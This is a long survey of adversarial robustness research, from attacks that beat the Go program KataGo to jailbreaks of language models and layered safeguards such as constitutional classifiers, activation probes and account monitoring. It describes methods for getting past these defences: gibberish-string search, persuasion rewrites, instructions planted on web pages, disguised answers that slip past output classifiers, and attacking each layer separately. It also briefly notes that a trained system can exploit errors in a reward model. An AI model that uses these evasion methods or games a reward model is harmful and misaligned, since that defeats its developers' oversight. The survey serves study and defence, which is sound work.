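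Wang was right that KataGo failed at the game it had been trained to play. But the critic had a point about how much the failure revealed, since a modest amount of search fixed it. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, gives the attack's limit as around eight visits per move, which is far below superhuman strength.

The team then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version, so the team trained a new one against it. The new attacker won without any scoring trick and also beat the original KataGo.

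### Capturing a ring

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used only 600 visits per move. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

In a typical game, the attacker builds a small group that looks dead by normal standards. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a closed ring. The attacker then slowly encircles the ring from outside and captures it. In one game the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10 and could still have saved the ring until move 189. The team's Go expert thought that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at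 over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that programs like his struggle to judge the status of rings, which are normally very rare. Wang and colleagues found support for this when they changed the colour of one stone to break a ring. The change barely affected the real state of the game but greatly changed the evaluations of many KataGo versions.

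More search helped. In eight of ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move with 500,000. But an attacker trained against deeper search set its traps further ahead. KataGo's decisive mistake came about 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 for an attacker trained against less search. In five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, KataGo still chose the losing move with a billion visits.

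The attacker was poor at ordinary Go. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and it ranked at about beginner level in more than 2,300 games on a public server. The result is a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and novices beat the attacker. The argument about transitivity had made such cycles seem unlikely at high levels of skill.

### People who copied the attack

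Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's game records. He then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help during play. Engadget covered the result in *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The Financial Times described Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking.

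Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, a separate program, at 100,000 visits, and other players used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The trained attacker did much worse against unfamiliar programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People could adapt the attack to a new opponent during play, while the attacker's search still modeled its opponent as KataGo.

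### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022 Wu added adversarial training to KataGo by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. This worked against the existing attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo, even when that version used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

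Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence more thoroughly, along with two others. They wanted a program that would avoid mistakes people can easily correct and that no attacker trained with little computation could reliably beat. The table shows how new attackers did. The last column compares the total computation that went into each attacker with the total for the program it attacked.

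| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
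| Vision transformer, ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

By the end of 2023, KataGo had trained on attack positions for a year, but attackers still found new kinds of ring that beat it. They also found an unrelated weakness, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so an attacking group that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marks the moves it forbids. Wu added examples of both attacks to the training in February 2024, but the May version lost to another kind of ring.

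Tseng and colleagues next ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained the defender until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new defender. The defender learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker it had trained on, and it also beat the earlier ones. But the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The rings in these attacks differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. People find them all about equally easy to handle, but training on some did not protect the defender from others.

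The team also trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the nine rounds of adversarial training did give protection when combined with more search. The training also weakened the network's ordinary play, just as adversarial training made image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. The original KataGo network beat the hardened one in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

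The 5% in the table understates how much compute this attack took relative to the defence, because the defender's total includes about 21,700 V100 GPU-days that KataGo had already used to learn Go. The nine rounds added about 6,600 GPU-days, and the separate attacker needed 1,401, about a fifth as much.

The last defence changed the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local way of evaluating groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues trained a program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it reached top human level at 32,768 visits. Without extra training, the original ring attacker beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and an adapted attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

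This attacker used 4.7 times as much computation as the defender in total, but most of that had gone into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting it took about 400 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer. The result rules out convolution as the sole cause of the vulnerability. In 2024 work cited by Tseng and colleagues, another team combined convolution and a transformer in one network and found it more robust to ring positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

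No later work appears to have produced a Go program that withstands new attacks of this kind. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still presents the KataGo attack as a leading example of how game-playing systems fail and describes a method called MADRID that searches for such failures without training an attacker.

### Self-play and average skill

The expectation that superhuman skill would remove easily exploited blunders failed for KataGo. People who held this expectation had rarely stated it as a forecast, so there are few caveats to consider. The test favoured them because KataGo was superhuman by a wide margin, its attackers could only make legal moves, and its developer repeatedly tried to remove the flaw.

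Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program trained only against copies of itself encounters the positions that its own style produces, and rings are rare among them. It can become extremely strong on those positions while still misjudging rings, because its opponent misjudges them too and doesn't exploit the mistake. The theorem about Nash equilibria concerns idealised self-play, and KataGo's training was evidently not close enough to it. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better, but Tseng and colleagues did not test this.

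The results for patches are less discouraging. Defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and most defences made the next attack harder. Tseng and colleagues thought that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. The main obstacle was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as training the defender against them. Their attackers also trained against a program that did not change. A developer who watches for repeated losses and updates the program during an attack would be harder to beat, although Pelrine's wins show that someone can prepare on a public program and then defeat a different one.

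The Financial Times reported that ChatGPT and most other widely used AI systems share KataGo's weakness, but games of Go can't establish that. A novice can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation, but KataGo has no way to use a verbal warning. A system that reasons in language might be able to use one, so researchers have to test language models directly.

Patching after a failure is also more acceptable in Go, where a failure loses only one game. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* raises greater concern about systems that run critical infrastructure and about learned reward models, which score another AI system's behaviour during training. The system being trained can find and exploit errors in the reward model's scores, even if nobody intends an attack.

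## Whether larger models and longer reasoning resist attack better

A more capable language model might recognise a trick that a weaker one misses. FAR.AI, a non-profit where several of KataGo's attackers work, wrote in the post *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) that "one might hope" that making models larger and adding some safety fine-tuning before release "will substantially improve model robustness".

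In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024), Gleave, one of those attackers, gave reasons for both optimism and pessimism. Some problems had gone unsolved through more than a decade of research until people solved them mostly with more computation and data, and robustness might be another. He expected jailbreaks that use gibberish strings to stop working eventually, given enough adversarial training. But other jailbreaks work like social engineering, for example by getting a model to adopt a persona. He thought these might work better on more capable models, which pick up more of the accidental patterns in their training data.

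Neither expectation came with a date or a measure. Some evidence already supported the pessimistic one. GPT-4 answered encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not decode. In 2024 Anil and colleagues found that filling a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour worked better as an attack on larger models.

### Model size and adversarial training

In *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested how size affects robustness in Pythia, a family of models that share the same training text and method but range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They turned each model into a classifier with two possible answers. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer into a wrong one, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful. The six tasks included detecting spam, telling whether a film review was positive, and choosing the more harmless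 of two chatbot replies. The attacker could add ten tokens to the text, chosen either at random or with GCG, Zou and colleagues' gradient-guided search for gibberish strings.

Larger models were usually, but not always, more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words. These results depended on stopping the attack early, because its success rate approached 100% with enough search steps.

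The effect of extra attack effort was much more regular. If p is the attack's success rate and C the computation the attacker spends, then approximately

p/(1 − p) = k × C^a,

where k and a are constants fitted to each model and task. On most tasks a was smaller for larger models, so additional effort gained the attacker less. As an illustration, suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time and the attacker then spends 100 times as much. With a = 0.5 the success rate rises to about 9%, and with a = 0.25 only to about 3%.

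The team later added a second model family, Qwen2.5, and another attack. Larger Qwen models did better on a test of refusing harmful requests, both before and after a GCG attack. As models grew larger, putting extra effort into the new attack helped the attacker less on the harmlessness task but more on the spam task.

Adversarial training improved robustness with much less computation than enlarging the model. Even on film reviews, where size helped most, enlarging the model reduced the success rate of a fixed attack from 99% to 15%, while adversarial training that used less than 2% of the original training computation reduced it from 95% to 2%. On spam, five rounds of adversarial training with 1,000 examples each brought the success rate below 10% for every model.

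Model size mattered more when the attack differed from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues trained the models on attack strings placed at the end of the text, then tested them with the strings inserted 90% of the way through. The larger models kept improving against this new attack as training went on, while some of the smallest stopped improving or got worse. But models trained on random strings had little protection against GCG, and only one of them kept GCG's success rate below 50%.

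The optimistic expectation is therefore partly right for classifiers of this kind, since increasing size and adding safety training improved robustness more than increasing size alone. As with the scaling laws for image classifiers, robustness improved too slowly with size to make attacks fail reliably. The largest model tested was also small by 2026 standards, and nearly all the experiments used classifiers rather than chat models.

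### Keeping up with the attacker

A model can become harder to attack while its developer falls further behind. Howe and colleagues compared the computation D spent on adversarial training with the computation A that an attacker needed to reach a 5% success rate on one input. On a graph where each step along either axis is a factor of ten, the results lie near a straight line, which means that

A = c × D^s,

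where s is the slope of the line and c is a constant. A slope of 1 means that doubling the defender's effort doubles the attacker's cost. The slope was below 1 on film reviews and about 1 for the smaller models on spam.

With an illustrative slope of 0.8 for film reviews, if the developer spends ten times as much on adversarial training, the attacker must spend 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as much. If the developer spends a thousand times as much, the attacker must spend about 250 times as much. Each increase makes the model more robust, but the developer's spending grows by a larger factor than the attacker's.

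Attack methods also change. Suppose an attack costs $100, and the developer's tenfold increase raises this to $630. If better search methods and cheaper chips meanwhile cut the attacker's costs by a factor of ten, the attack costs $63. The new model would look better in any test that used the old attack at the old price, but it would be cheaper to break than before.

The attacker also starts with an advantage, because one attack took orders of magnitude less computation than the training meant to prevent it. Gleave pointed out that large developers have more resources than most attackers, but that more capable models are also more valuable targets. The developer trains the model once, while A is the computation needed to attack a single input, so an attacker who has to search again for every request may eventually use more computation than the developer did. The developer largely loses this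 advantage if one jailbreak works on many requests and people share it.

### More time to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and a developer can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether this extra computation protects a model against attack. They thought that making models larger had done little to make them robust without adversarial training, and hoped that longer reasoning might "unlock the benefits of scale".

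The researchers attacked two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much the models reasoned. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker could write almost anything. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. In another test, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output a particular word. The attacks included long prompts full of misleading examples and a second language model that could try up to 25 times.

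On many of these tasks, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, although the team had not trained it against them. In some cases the rate rose at first, perhaps because a model needs some minimum amount of reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. Longer reasoning also improves performance on ordinary tasks, whereas adversarial training usually made image classifiers and Go programs worse at them.

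For harmful requests, longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the attacking model's success rate. The attacker often found a wording for which an answer did not clearly break the rules. Even human graders may disagree, for example, about whether a general answer to a request for help with plagiarism is harmful. Zaremba and colleagues compared the model under attack to a judge and its safety rules to the law. More time can help a judge apply a clear law to an unusual case, but it doesn't close loopholes.

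Longer reasoning can also create a weakness. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also became more robust when they reasoned for longer, provided the attacker could not see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. The likely reason is that each extra step is another chance to reveal forbidden material. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of containing some, 100 steps would reveal it about 10% of the time and 1,000 steps about 63% of the time, even if the final answer was a refusal. A developer can hide the reasoning of a model it runs itself, but not that of a model people run on their own computers.

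*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found another limit: extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust. It proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Adversarial training, or even light fine-tuning on attacked data, should then increase the benefit of each additional reasoning step. Longer reasoning is therefore more a complement to adversarial training than a substitute for it.

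OpenAI's researchers had said only that longer reasoning "has the potential to improve adversarial robustness". That forecast has been correct for tasks with clear rules when the model's reasoning is hidden. These results do not support the stronger forecast that enough reasoning would stop jailbreaks.

### Three Anthropic models in 2026

If more capable models were more robust, each new release should be harder to attack than the last. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compared three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1) on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to child safety.

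All three models faced two kinds of automated attack. In tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, keeps the most promising and develops them further, to a depth of three steps. In the persuasion attack, it rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority, without receiving the target's reply. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judging models, all from different companies, classified the answer as harmful.

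| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success of persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| The same, if one judge is enough | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| The same, if all five must agree | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |
| Attempts that received any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
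| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is the better-supported result, because both faced the same attacking model and Fable 5 did better regardless of how many judges had to agree. But under tree search, most of Fable 5's advantage came from returning more empty responses. When it answered, tree search succeeded against it nearly as often as against Opus 4.8.

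The decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain. Franco tested Fable 5.1 months later with a newer attacking model, which might have written more persuasive prompts, and did not retest Fable 5 with it. He argued that a stronger attacker should have improved both attacks about equally, yet the gap was far larger for persuasion. This argument is not decisive, because skilful wording may matter more when the attacker has only one try. However, a stronger attacker can't explain why tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Fable 5.1 is probably safer than Fable 5 in that area and more vulnerable to persuasion in others, but the size of the change is unknown. Whether it is less robust than Opus 4.8 depends on how many judges' votes are required, since Opus 4.8 did worse when one or two were enough.

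Franco's institute develops HackAgent, the attack software used in the study, so it has an interest in showing that the software works. The report contains no funding statement. Nobody checked the judges' verdicts by hand on a large scale. The study also left out the filters and monitoring that surround a deployed product, which would lower the attacks' success rates.

Older tricks (encodings, split-up requests and standard role-play prompts) succeeded in only 0.17% of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. In 2023, a single unusual encoding worked on more than a third of requests to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The two tests used different requests and judges, but the drop is large enough to suggest real progress against known attacks.

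### Why a success rate needs a budget

An attack's success rate reveals little about a model's security without the attacker's budget. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that complies with a harmful request immediately and another that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. If the attacker is allowed ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both. The paper proposes counting the arithmetic operations an attack requires, much as cryptographers measure the work needed to break a cipher.

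Even attempts can differ enormously in cost. Processing text takes about two operations per parameter per token. One step of GCG in their set-up tests 128 candidate strings and computes a gradient, which they count as three more passes. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a 100-token prompt, that is

131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 ≈ 183 trillion operations.

An attack that puts the request into a ready-made template only requires the model to write an answer. A 250-token answer takes about 3.5 trillion operations, some 50 times fewer, not counting those needed to judge it.

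The table shows the average number of operations, in trillions, needed to reach a 50% success rate against three sizes of Qwen2.5. The success rate after ten steps is in brackets.

| Parameters | GCG | Repeated rewriting by another model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

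The compute needed for GCG rose twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the largest model is 14 times the size and takes about 14 times as much compute to run. Most of the increase therefore comes from each step taking more compute, and only a small part from the larger model being harder to attack. Size gave little protection against attacks that need less compute, which still succeeded more than 90% of the time within ten steps, and an attacker free to choose would use those.

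Further training didn't always help either. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model with public versions from each stage of its training. Template attacks succeeded 50% of the time after the first stage of instruction training and 90% after the last. Safety training of a Qwen3 model reduced the success rate of repeated rewriting from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%.

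By these standards, the attacks on Anthropic's models were limited. Persuasion took one attempt per request, and just over half of the successful tree searches against each Fable model succeeded at the first step. The 8.19% for Fable 5.1 is therefore the success rate of a limited automated attack, and more determined attackers could probably do better, as the human competitors did in the 2025 study of twelve defences.

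Counting operations leaves out human skill and treats each attack as a fresh search. GCG strings that Ehghaghi and colleagues computed on one model worked 15% of the time on another, without repeating the compute-heavy search on the target. A complete account of the attacker's budget would also state what access the attacker had, how many people took part and whether a successful prompt could be reused.

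## Layered classifier safeguards for deployed language models

A developer that cannot train a model to refuse every harmful request can still make misuse slow, difficult and easy to detect. In 2024 and 2025 leading companies adopted this more modest aim for a few dangerous subjects, especially biological and chemical weapons. They kept refusal training and added separate protections around the model. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) reported that Anthropic used this approach for Claude Opus 4, that OpenAI used it for its GPT-5 models, and that Google DeepMind had promised something similar. They also warned that the security of these systems was unclear, because few researchers had tried to attack them.

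In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted any jailbreak to either be narrow or require extensive resources to produce, and it wanted to monitor use closely enough to shut down attacks that succeeded. It suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

### Classifiers built from written rules

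*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, which uses two classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier scores the answer after every token, estimating whether the finished answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. This lets users read answers as the model writes them.

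Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned on synthetic examples. The examples are based on a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English. In the chemical-weapons version, explaining the properties of household chemicals is allowed and acquiring restricted chemicals is not. A model without refusal training wrote questions and answers to illustrate each rule. The team translated and paraphrased these examples, combined them with known jailbreak styles and generated new attacks. It also added many harmless conversations so that the classifiers would learn what to let through. To cover a new danger, a developer can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

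The remaining layers work more slowly. A company can monitor accounts for repeated suspicious requests and ban their owners, and it can retrain a classifier when someone reports a new jailbreak. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate such cases.

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. A novice needs detailed answers to nearly all the questions along the way and can't tell which answers are wrong, so a jailbreak that works on only a few questions is much less useful.

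### The bounty and the automated test

To test the first system, Anthropic invited 405 people to a private programme on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 active participants tried to get the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

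None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine answered more than six to that standard. When the graders required the full detail of an unguarded model, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. Many answers scored highly because of weaknesses in the grading, which rewarded very long answers and answers to a milder version of the question. One report appeared to succeed completely, but it relied on a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer.

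The team used the best participant's record to illustrate the effect on a complex project. If a project has ten steps that each require a detailed answer, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting each answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are equally hard and independent. It understates the attacker's chance of success if the attacker can try again or find the missing steps elsewhere.

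The system that passed this test was unusable because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team therefore trained a second, more permissive pair of classifiers on a different constitution, which covered only chemical weapons, and tested the pair on automatically generated jailbreaks. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that worked from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

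People spent thousands of hours attacking a different system from the one with the low refusal rate. The automated test included types of attack absent from the training data, but the attacks did not adapt to the classifiers. Fixed tests like this had made most of the academic defences broken in 2025 look stronger than they were.

A later public challenge produced a universal jailbreak. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists one fully successful human attack in more than 3,700 hours. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also reports one.

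### A successor with a probe

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic found in the first design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which had no access to the question, did not flag it. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference worried the team because it suggested that attackers could find versions that reduced the model's capability less.

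The team's first remedy was a single classifier that evaluates the answer together with the question. It worked better than the old pair of classifiers but needed 50% more computation. The second remedy was to screen all traffic with a check that needs little computation and send only suspicious exchanges to the more demanding classifier. In the final version, the screening check is a probe on the model's internal activations.

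A linear probe is a weighted sum of these activations. The model has already computed them, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a public model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe was more complicated because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring the opening as safe. The team therefore gave more weight to the points where the probe's score was highest. With their settings, a point with a score of +3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so one token at +10 among fifteen at −1 gives an average of about −0.3, and the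 exchange is not flagged.

The table compares four designs that people attacked for rewards. A high-risk jailbreak is one that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computation, relative to the first design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
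| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The savings are the best-supported result. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests, compared with 3,800 at the rate published in 2025. Most of that drop did not come from the probe, because the older design refused only 0.073% of requests in the 2026 comparison.

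The gain in robustness is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The designs also protected different models, and the later tests used different rewards and questions. All three newer designs had lower rates than the first, so a real improvement is likely, but the figures are not enough to show that the last design is better than the two before it.

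Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,736 hours. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because participants in the third design's bounty found none either. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using substantial effort and automated tools.

### Google's probes for Gemini

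Google has put probes into its public Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that these requests are hard to filter because they can look very much like a security engineer's ordinary work, so a strict filter will annoy many legitimate users.

Their main difficulty was long prompts. Probes that performed well on short texts did badly on these, partly because a common design averages the scores of all the tokens. If a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores +5 and the other 9,900 tokens score −1, the average is −0.94 and the prompt looks safe. Taking the highest score instead would catch the passage. The team's new designs use variants of this, such as taking the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens.

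The best probes made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system, in which the probe decides the clear cases and the language model decides the uncertain ones, made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

These error figures combine missed attacks and false alarms on test data, with the most weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic, so they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's refusal and jailbreak rates. Kramár and colleagues are blunter than Anthropic about robustness, writing that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks".

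Anthropic, by contrast, argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal states than its final output. The evidence for this is thin. Circuit breakers, which also act on internal states, failed completely in the 2025 study of twelve defences, and Google's result also casts doubt on the claim. Anthropic's final design has a low jailbreak rate, but that rate measures the whole system rather than the probe alone.

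### When layers fail together

The case for layers rests on multiplication. If three layers each miss 5% of attacks and their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%.

If three layers each miss 5% of attacks and fail independently, 0.0125% of attacks get past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, 5% get through, 400 times the independent rate, and the second and third layers stop no additional attacks. Even if only 1% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three share, at least 1% get through, 80 times the independent rate.

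When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their bounty, 14% succeeded against a model with refusal training only. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that had passed the input classifier, so the two did not fail on all the same inputs. Testing whether their failures were independent would also require the output classifier's miss rate on its own.

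Cunningham and colleagues measured overlap more directly by comparing how different classifiers ranked about 7,000 exchanges from attackers. The probe agreed with an external classifier less than two external classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers did. The probe's errors are therefore more independent, but not fully. All these components learned from the same kind of artificial data, so they could all miss a danger that the written rules omit.

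An attacker's choice of attacks can also make the layers' failures dependent. At a 5% chance per try, beating three independent layers at once takes 8,000 tries on average. An attacker who could work on each layer separately and then combine the results would need about 20 tries for each, or 60 in all. Multiplying the layers' failure rates therefore gives a much better estimate of performance against unselected attacks than against a patient attacker.

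Account monitoring probably fails more independently of an existing text classifier than a second text classifier would, because it relies on a user's behaviour over time instead of the wording of one exchange. No published measurement confirms this for a deployed system.

### What government testers found

The best outside evidence comes from AISI, whose staff pose as attackers and report what they find to the companies. By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

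The effort needed to break safeguards had risen steeply in at least one case. AISI compared two leading systems, which it did not name, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards on questions about biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this kind of progress "huge strides".

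The 40-fold figure compares two systems and is not an industry average. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Protection also varied by subject. Davies (2025), *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, reported that breaking a model took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. This is partly because companies aim their extra classifiers at particular subjects, and partly because some kinds of misuse resemble few legitimate requests, so their filters can be stricter.

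General ability explained little of the difference in robustness between models. In a public attack competition, scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation. AISI attributed the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them. It added that a more capable model can be easier to misuse if it understands a language or code that a weaker monitor does not. The theoretical results on filters rely on the same gap between model and monitor.

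AISI later automated the search for universal jailbreaks and found them for both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. AISI cautioned that developing the method took months of expert work, and that reproducing it would take a researcher at a leading company several weeks even with help. Each attack also sent hundreds of thousands of queries. The tests on OpenAI's system ran from accounts exempt from banning, and an ordinary account that triggered so many flags would probably have lost access. AISI therefore recommended monitoring patterns across many interactions, because a filter that checks one exchange at a time is difficult to defend against such a search. Both companies have since added countermeasures.

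### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. According to early Anthropic data quoted in Daily Excelsior's *Anthropic Ships Its Most Powerful Model With Built-In Refusals*, at least 95% of sessions ran without this fallback.

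Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With the safeguards bypassed, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

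Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. It reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, although it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. It says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

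Within about two weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted ordinary coding and debugging more often. The 99% figure applies only to this known technique, not to adaptive attacks.

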